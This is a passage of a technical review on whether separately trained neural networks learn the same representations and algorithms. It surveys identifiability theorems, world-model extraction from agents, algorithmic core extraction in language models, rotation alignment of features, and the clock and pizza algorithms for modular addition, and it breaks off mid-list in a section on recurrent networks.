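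The theorems apply only partly to transformers. Each block of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from block to block. Weak alignment spreads backwards through the residual stream, but the stream's individual coordinates have no special status because no nonlinear operation acts on them one at a time. Strong alignment can therefore hold only inside the blocks, for example among the hidden units between two matrices. Testing for matching units in the residual stream will miss matches inside the blocks.

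Yamins and Nayebi cite broad experimental support for the theory, including recurrent networks whose dynamics became more similar on harder tasks while their weights became less similar. These trends are consistent with the theory but do not show that the networks meet its conditions.

### What equal outputs fix at the final layer

A different theorem needs no assumption about minimality in the earlier layers, but it reaches only the last one. Most classifiers and language models finish in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), called an embedding, and has one vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The score of an answer is the dot product of the two, and the softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

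p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Comparing each answer with a reference answer y₀ removes the sum:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every input and answer. The left side is then the same for both, so the right side must be too. If the embeddings have M dimensions, take M answers whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. With primes for the second model,

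Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The same invertible matrix A works for every input. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from this result, called linear identifiability. It requires what they call diversity, meaning that both the embeddings and the answer vectors, measured as differences from a reference, must span all M dimensions.

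Diversity requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the dimension of the final layer. Language models can easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer embedding dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer cannot meet it, because its answer vectors have at most nine independent differences. The final layer can therefore vary along at least 503 dimensions without affecting the probabilities.

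Even when diversity holds, A may stretch some directions heavily and shrink others. Two models with identical outputs can therefore get a low CKA score even though their CCA score is perfect.

### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated embeddings

Separate training runs never produce exactly equal probabilities, so in practice it matters whether nearly equal probabilities are enough to ensure that a linear map relates two models' embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues measure the gap between the models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log probability, weighted by the probability the first model gives each answer. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the embeddings.

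In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the answer vectors are arranged like the hands of a clock, all with length ρ, and the embedding of each input points towards the vector of its most likely answer. To build the second model, they shuffle the vectors among the answers and move each group of embeddings along with its answer, keeping every length and angle the same. "Cat" might be next to "dog" and "horse" in the first model, and next to "ship" and "truck" in the second. The most likely answer keeps its score, but the other scores change because they depend on which answers are nearby.

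With six evenly spaced answers and an embedding of length 1 that points straight at one of them, each neighbouring answer gets exp(−ρ/2) times the probability of the top answer. At ρ = 3 this factor is 0.22, so the two models give the runners-up clearly different probabilities. At ρ = 18 it is about 0.0001, so the runners-up have almost no probability on which the models could differ. The embeddings do not change as ρ grows. In a simulation over this range, Nielsen and colleagues found that the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001 (1 would be a perfect linear match).

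The same construction also works for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends only on the probability assigned to the correct answer. If every input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss even when no linear map relates their embeddings. A softmax model cannot reach zero loss, so there is no optimum at which this loss would force the two models' probabilities to be identical.

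Nielsen and colleagues tested whether training produces such pairs by training image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours varied. In one run the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation between their embeddings was 0.55.

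These models illustrate the shuffling, but not the theorem's extreme case. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large, so they performed similarly but assigned different probabilities. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. With more dimensions, a class can be close to many others at once, so training might not have had to place some classes next to each other at the expense of others.

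Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares the models' log probabilities, scales them so that their overall spread does not dominate, and measures how much the differences vary across inputs and across answers. Unlikely answers count fully in this distance but have little effect on the KL divergence. For example, if one model gives an answer a probability of one in ten thousand and another gives it one in a hundred million, the KL divergence hardly changes, but the log probabilities differ by about 9.2. When the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 0 means that they match up to rotation and scaling.

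The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For two dimensions the threshold is 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. For 768 dimensions it is about 0.00065. Ordinary training does not optimize for anything this strict, because its loss depends only on the total probability of the wrong answers, not on how the model ranks them.

Another experiment fits poorly with the advice to use networks just large enough for the task. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths on an artificial classification problem, with twenty random starts for each width. The wider networks were more similar to one another in both outputs and embeddings. The embeddings always had two dimensions, so the extra units were all in earlier layers, and their spare capacity did not make the final representations more varied.

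### Reading a world model from behaviour

Other theorems supporting the demanding-task view do not compare two networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what any agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals over many steps. Their answer is a world model, meaning a good estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

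Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes directly, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An outsider who can question the policy can then compute an estimate P̂ with

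|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001.

Each question offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times, or it can step right first, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than k times. After the first step the result depends only on chance, so an optimal robot starts with the step that goes with the likelier outcome. The chance of at most five openings is 0.42, so for k = 5 the robot steps right. The chance of at most six is 0.61, so for k = 6 it steps left. From this switch in the robot's first step alone, the experimenter can estimate that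 the door's probability of opening is near 6 in 20, or 0.3.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As their agents learned to pursue longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though every agent broke the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. But they also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals one step ahead, no procedure can extract any information about the probabilities from its policy.

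*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half or above, an agent could choose between the two bets by flipping a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also simplifies the goals to a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the same door, one opening has probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343, and four have 0.240. An optimal robot would pick three failures over one opening, but one opening over four failures. Those two choices alone place the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

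The extension also covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, but the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing useful could be optimal without a model of the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

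None of this shows how the agent computes, because the procedure uses only the policy. Two agents with the same policy yield the same world model, even if their internal mechanisms differ. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can take the right first step, then move at random, and still be optimal. An agent that looked up its first step in a stored table and then moved at random would therefore be optimal for every goal in the proof. The table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though the agent never predicted a next state or planned a route.

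A truly general agent could not rely on such a table because the table would be too large. With 20 states and five actions, there are more than 2⁴⁰⁰ goals that offer two alternatives of two steps each, and no network could store an answer for every one. The agent would need a more compact procedure, but the theorem does not determine which one. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. To learn whether a network uses a world model, researchers have to find candidate representations in its activations and change them.

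### From final layers to algorithms

Linear identifiability provides the starting point for zippering. If two models satisfy diversity and give exactly the same probabilities, their final embeddings are weakly aligned. If the earlier layers are also minimal and the other conditions hold, the agreement spreads back to individual units. This argument does not apply to the shuffled models of Nielsen and colleagues, because a small KL divergence does not ensure that the final layers are weakly aligned. Nielsen and colleagues regarded identifiability of the intermediate layers as an open problem in 2025. Yamins and Nayebi solve it for minimal networks, but no one has measured how many trained networks are minimal.

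If the whole chain holds, it also determines the algorithm. Two networks whose units match one to one at every layer carry out the same steps, so one cannot sort a list while the other counts. Sun and Toneva's transformers do differ in this way on a shared task, but the theorems do not cover them because their outputs agree only approximately, their inputs are lists of whole numbers rather than a continuous range, and nobody built them to be minimal. Trained networks could fall outside the theorems for the same reasons. The theorems give strong reasons to expect matching internals when two minimal networks compute the same function over a continuous range of inputs, but they do not show that training on a hard task makes two networks compute the same function.

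## The view that networks share an algorithm but not its implementation

A third view is that training determines the algorithm a network follows, but not which coordinates represent the computation or which components carry it out. Two training runs could then produce unrelated weights that implement the same algorithm. This view lies between the claim that training leaves the mechanism open and the claim that hard tasks force a particular one.

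An early version of this view appears in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). The geometry of the networks' activity varied with their architecture and nonlinearity, but their fixed points, the states in which activity doesn't change, were arranged in much the same way. Schiffman (2026) makes the fullest case for the view in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. The paper opens with the claim that "training selects for behavior, not circuitry", and Schiffman concludes that researchers should study what recurs across runs instead of the details of any one network.

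### Extracting a core

The idea comes from the theory of linear systems. A linear system's behaviour depends only on the parts of its internal state that the input can influence and that in turn influence the output. Removing the other parts leaves the smallest system with that behaviour, which is unique up to an invertible change of coordinates.

Transformers are not linear, so Schiffman's method, algorithmic core extraction (ACE), only approximates this. It looks for directions in a layer that vary across inputs and also affect the output. The activations for N inputs, minus their average, form a table H with one row per input. A second table, J, records how much each relevant output would change if each activation changed slightly. ACE multiplies the two and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the product into separate patterns and ranks them by size:

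HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The sizes are in Σ. The first r columns of U, written Uᵣ, are the largest patterns, and HᵀUᵣ maps them back to r directions in the layer. The core is the space these directions span.

Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated directions. Activity along A has a spread of 10 but no effect on the output. Activity along B has a spread of 5, and each unit changes the output by 2. Activity along C has a spread of only 0.01, but each unit changes the output by 20. Multiplying spread by effect per unit gives 0, 10 and 0.2, so a one-dimensional core is direction B. Ranking the directions by variance alone would select A, and ranking them by sensitivity alone would select C.

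Two ablations then test the core. The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task when only the core's part of the activation remains, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when that part is removed. ACE ranks its directions without using these ablations, so a core can fail either test. Finally, Schiffman fits a matrix to how positions in the core change and compares its eigenvalues. These describe growth, decay and rotation, and do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

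### A chain of four symbols

Schiffman's simplest experiment uses sequences of four symbols. At each step, the sequence repeats its current symbol with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next symbol in a fixed cycle. Three one-layer transformers with different random initial weights learned to predict the next symbol with 74.8% accuracy (the best possible is 75%), but their weights were almost uncorrelated.

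ACE found a three-dimensional core in each network's 64-dimensional hidden state. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core and fell to between 24% and 26% without it, about the rate for guessing. The cores of different runs overlapped by 0.02 to 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. Two random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05, on average, so the trained cores were no closer together than chance. But canonical correlation analysis, which ignores invertible linear changes of coordinates, matched them almost perfectly. Schiffman puts the average correlation near 0.99, although the values listed for each pair of runs average 0.975 to 0.985.

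The eigenvalues of the matrices fitted to the three cores also matched those of the chain's transition matrix. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every such chain has, the transition matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50. The fitted matrices gave 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.48 to 0.51.

These matches are weaker evidence than they look. A core that records only the current symbol contains four points, one per symbol. Unless the points lie in a plane, an affine map can carry them exactly onto any other four points in three dimensions. Any two such cores would therefore correlate perfectly, whatever the networks did with the symbol. Their eigenvalues would also match, because the data determine which symbol comes next. From any point, the average next position is 0.75 times that point plus 0.25 times the next symbol's point, wherever the four points lie. The accuracy test is also easy to pass,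 since the best guess is always to repeat the current symbol.

The experiment could still have failed to find a clean code for the symbol. With 12 networks, Schiffman compared the cores with random three-dimensional subspaces and with cores from untrained networks. The strongest of the three canonical correlations was about 0.9 even for the controls, but the weakest was 0.95 for trained cores, 0.45 for untrained networks and 0.16 for random subspaces. Neither control recovered the chain's eigenvalues. Training therefore produces a compact code for the current symbol in every run, but the task is so simple that the networks had little opportunity to use different algorithms.

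### Grammatical number in six language models

Schiffman also applied ACE to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular even though the nearest noun is plural. The output score is the model's preference for *are* and *were* over *is* and *was*.

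In each model, a single direction in a late layer was enough. Schiffman flipped it by reflecting the activation h about the average activation μ along that direction, q:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·q]q

This turns a singular signal into an equally strong plural one and leaves every other direction unchanged. The table gives the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular prompt. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

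| Model | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman flipped it during free text generation, GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal". The errors also occurred with verbs that were not used to find the axis, so the axis seems to represent grammatical number in general.

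Removing the axis pushed performance well below chance, so the rest of the activation still contains information about grammatical number that favours the wrong verb. A likely source is the second noun, which in these prompts always has the opposite number to the subject.

Positions along the axis correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the three GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Much of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two models that separate singular from plural prompts will place them at correlated positions. More informatively, the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the models also order the singular prompts somewhat similarly along the axis.

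### A task with two steps

Indirect object identification requires more computation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". To do so, it has to detect which name is repeated and choose the other one.

ACE first found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the final word. Flipping it reversed the answer, but removing it often had little effect, so it failed the necessity test. Schiffman then extracted cores at two positions, the repeated name and the final word, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. The smallest pairs of cores that passed every test had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, or 1.6% to 4.8% of a layer's width. On new sentences and names, keeping only these cores preserved the answer, and flipping either one reversed it. Removing both lowered scores to between 0.53 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Random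 subspaces of the same size failed all these tests.

Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the final word from the core at the repeated name. When Schiffman replaced the state at the repeated name with the one from the partner prompt, the matrix predicted 77% of the resulting change at the final word, averaged over the models. A matrix carried over from another model predicted 60%, and one carried over with scrambled alignment predicted about 0%.

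Transferring the matrix between the two models requires a linear map between their cores at each position. If both maps fit well, the transferred matrix will approximate the receiving model's own, so its success mainly confirms that the cores match. This is still informative because the core at the repeated name lies between a quarter and halfway through the network, where models that give the same answers need not have matching cores.

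### Features that match after a rotation

If networks differ only in their coordinates, a change of coordinates should turn one network's activations into another's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that this change is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. McCann tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active features. The encoder detects which features are present, and the decoder stores the direction each one adds.

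McCann trained an autoencoder on one run of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and applied it to eight other runs. At most layers, the autoencoder reconstructed their activations less accurately than always predicting the average would. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit one rotation for each pair of runs. After the activations were rotated, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of brackets gave similar results.

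McCann concludes that features are universal up to rotation, and predicts that tools defined on activations will transfer between models better than tools defined on weights or components. The activation-based tools include autoencoders, probes (which detect whether a concept is present) and steering vectors (which researchers add to activations to change behaviour).

Parts of McCann's own data count against the strong form of this claim:

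- Good reconstruction does not show that features match. On the bracket network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations of other runs.
- A more direct test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs. In Pythia, the average correlation between runs rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.
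- Decoder directions matched across runs *before* any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 in Pythia. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should have destroyed that match. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders began from the same random values and stayed close to them.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the decoder match. Among autoencoders trained on the *same* model from different random starts, fewer than 4% of features had a unique partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

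Murphy and Brostow (2026) give better evidence for rotation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions transferred with the best unrestricted linear map. Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), rotation was the best of several ways to move steering vectors between models, and the moved vectors scored only 5.6 points below vectors made for the target model.

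Some activation tools transfer between models better than others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used linear maps fitted on neutral text to transfer probes and steering directions between three language models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that vectors that change the language of a reply transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. Being able to read a concept from two models' activations is therefore weak evidence that both models use it in the same way.

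### When the standard of sameness is too loose

A critic can object that any two networks that do the same task will appear to share an algorithm if researchers have enough freedom in how they match them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, for a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. In this test, researchers fit an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

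Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves the task. One assumption is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct. Each layer then contains the whole input in some form, so a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. In their experiments, nonlinear maps scored 100% on indirect object identification in language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps scored near 100% only after the model was trained.

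Restricting the comparison to linear maps helps, but not always enough. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used a trained linear map to join the early layers of a network that classified plain patches of colour to the later layers of one that classified handwritten digits. The combined network sorted the ten colours with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. Even ten clusters of random noise worked in place of the early layers. As with Schiffman's four symbols, a linear map can move a few well-separated clusters to wherever the later layers need them.

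Two models with equal output probabilities must match linearly at the final layer under the diversity condition of Nielsen and colleagues, so a linear match there may show only that the models behave alike. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists already consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

By this standard, the rotation result is the most informative. Equal outputs do not limit how much one model's representations are stretched relative to another's, so aligning separately trained models could easily have required a general linear map. A rotation does nearly as well, which suggests that something besides the outputs limits the stretching. But the result does not favour the third position over the view that demanding tasks force a mechanism, since that view also predicts matching geometry.

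The tests on indirect object identification could also have failed, and one did, because the core at the final word was not necessary. After Schiffman removed the effects of the task's variables and sentence templates, the three leading canonical correlations between models' final-word cores were 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 for scrambled prompts. The models therefore share more than the answer, but far less than the nearly perfect correlations in the four-symbol task suggest.

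### Whether a shared subspace is a shared algorithm

A core shows where task information is, but not the sequence of steps that makes up an algorithm. The agreement axis is in the last eighth of every model, and in the final layer of two of them. By that point, the model may already have computed whether the subject is singular or plural, so a shared axis shows a common format for the result, not a common way of computing it. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting transformers, for example, each give a yes-or-no answer, so a one-dimensional core just before the output could match across all of them even though their algorithms differ.

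The two cores for indirect object identification come closer to an algorithm, because they separate an earlier state from a later one and a fitted matrix links them. But they do not show how a model detects the repeated name or which attention heads carry the information forward. McCann's runs suggest that such details vary. On the bracket task, the damage from removing each component in one run correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in another, even after alignment. Schiffman accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control are "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism". To show that two networks share an algorithm, researchers would need to compare cores at intermediate steps where rival algorithms would produce different contents. For Sun and Toneva's transformers, that would mean looking for a partly sorted list in one network and a running count in the other.

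## Whether small networks trained separately find the same solution

Researchers can inspect every intermediate step in a small enough network, so small tasks are the best place to find out whether separate runs use the same algorithm. The three views predict different results. If the loss leaves the mechanism open and nothing else narrows it, separate runs should arrive at different algorithms. If networks share an algorithm but not its implementation, the runs should carry out the same steps with different weights and units. The demanding-task view predicts that runs will differ on easy tasks and become more alike as the task gets harder. Finding different algorithms on a toy task is therefore evidence against a shared algorithm, but it is also what the demanding-task view predicts.

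### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add mod 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and worked out from its weights how it adds. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Later papers call this the clock algorithm.

On a twelve-hour clock, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, so 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1). It adds the angles with two identities from trigonometry:

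cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the point at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one. The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

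With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would beat its neighbours by only 0.0015. The network widens the gap by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. Suppose a second twelve-hour clock moves 150° per number. On that clock 0 and 2 score −0.87, so their total over both clocks is zero. The best wrong answers are now 3 and 11, which total 1 against the right answer's 2, so the gap has grown from 0.13 to 1.

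Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, each with its own step, or frequency. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

### A second algorithm on the same circle

The clock algorithm must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition mod 59 with the attention fixed at a constant value, so the attention layer could only add the two numbers' coordinates. These networks still learned the task.

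They did it by averaging the two numbers' positions. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is (0.93, 0.25), also at 15°. For 8 and 5 it is (−0.68, −0.18), at 195°, directly opposite. All pairs that sum to 1 on the clock have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, and Zhong and colleagues named the method the pizza algorithm. To find the right line, a network only needs absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute.

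The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the disc, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms score a candidate answer c as follows:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

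The extra factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the outputs contain some evidence of the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in a constant-attention network. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle alone, the network's accuracy was 32.8%. It needs several circles because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another.

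Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the change came at a higher share. Some networks appeared to use both algorithms at once, on different circles. This is good evidence that the task alone does not determine the algorithm, but weaker evidence that separate runs of one design learn different algorithms, because the largest changes came from varying the architecture.

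Most of the networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those solutions unexplained. Their threshold was strict, so some excluded networks may have used imperfect circles. Still, when *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, the claim depends partly on which networks those studies examined.

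### From addition to other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the universality hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. They trained small networks to combine two operations from a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to make another in the set and each can be undone. Modular addition is one example of a group, and the 120 ways to reorder five objects form another.

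They proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. The network turns each operation into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes that candidate, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The correct candidate gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

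Each group has a fixed collection of basic matrix sets, and a network can use any combination of them that distinguishes the answers. For modular addition, the sets correspond to frequencies. For the 120 reorderings of five items, six sets are useful, and the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them. When the researchers rebuilt its outputs from those two alone, the test loss fell by 70%.

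Across runs, the networks used only sets from this list, but they differed in which sets they used, how many, and in what order they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share features and circuits. They conclude that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

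Even the weak version was soon challenged. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a block of related operations, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. Chughtai and colleagues' account had passed checks against outputs, weights and ablations, but passing such checks evidently does not rule out a rival description of the same networks.

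### One template for the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm for modular addition. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. To find 10 + 3 mod 12, for example, one can take the sum's remainders on division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The first remainder leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10 as possible answers, and the second leaves 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1.

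A prime such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the exact method fails. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact lists with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. If the answer is 1, the ordinary twelve-hour clock narrows it to 1 and its nearest neighbours, 0 and 2. On the clock that moves 150° per number, the nearest neighbours of 1 are 6 and 8, so combining the two clocks leaves only 1.

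This account also predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if a network draws m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. There was one exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every available frequency, and adding either a layer or an embedding reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

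They compare their template to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. The template is abstract, but not so abstract that it would fit anything. A lookup table would not fit it, since the table's units need not respond to neighbouring numbers on a circle, and the logarithmic growth could have failed to appear. However, the template reveals little about how a given network combines the two inputs, which was the original difference between clock and pizza.

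Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went back to that difference. They grouped the units of the first hidden layer by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Before the ReLU, a typical unit's value is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are offsets that the unit learns for each input. If the two offsets are equal in every unit, the group's activity is exactly the pizza disc. If they are unrelated, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither case gives the clock's circle.

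In hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention, which were thought to be clocks, had almost the same distribution of offsets as those with constant attention. Both kinds produced the disc, and so did one of the trained clock networks that Zhong and colleagues published. If this is right, the rotated point that Nanda and colleagues found comes from the ReLU layer after the attention, not from the attention itself. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced the torus.

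Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the universality hypothesis still holds because the disc is a flattened version of the torus. That standard is generous, since flattening loses information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both map to the centre of the disc but to different points on the torus, so one circle is enough to distinguish them in a torus network but not in a disc network.

These networks therefore share a general algorithm, and the first layer's activity usually has the same shape across runs of one architecture. The networks differ in their frequencies and weights, and sometimes in how they combine the inputs. This pattern fits the shared-algorithm view best, at least among the networks with circular solutions.

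Whether networks seem to share an algorithm depends heavily on how their computation is described, as work on modular multiplication shows. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on this task used all the frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the use of a tool suited to addition. Every non-zero number mod 7 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7. Relabelling the numbers by their exponents showed that the networks use a few clean frequencies, as in addition.

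### What 3,400 recurrent networks have in common

Modular addition has a fixed difficulty, so it can't test whether harder tasks make networks more alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this directly with 3,400 recurrent networks, usually training 50 from different random starts in each condition. They used four tasks:

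- remembering the last signal on each of several on-off channels
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
- producing a sine wave of a requested frequency
- tracking a position from a stream of speeds and directions.

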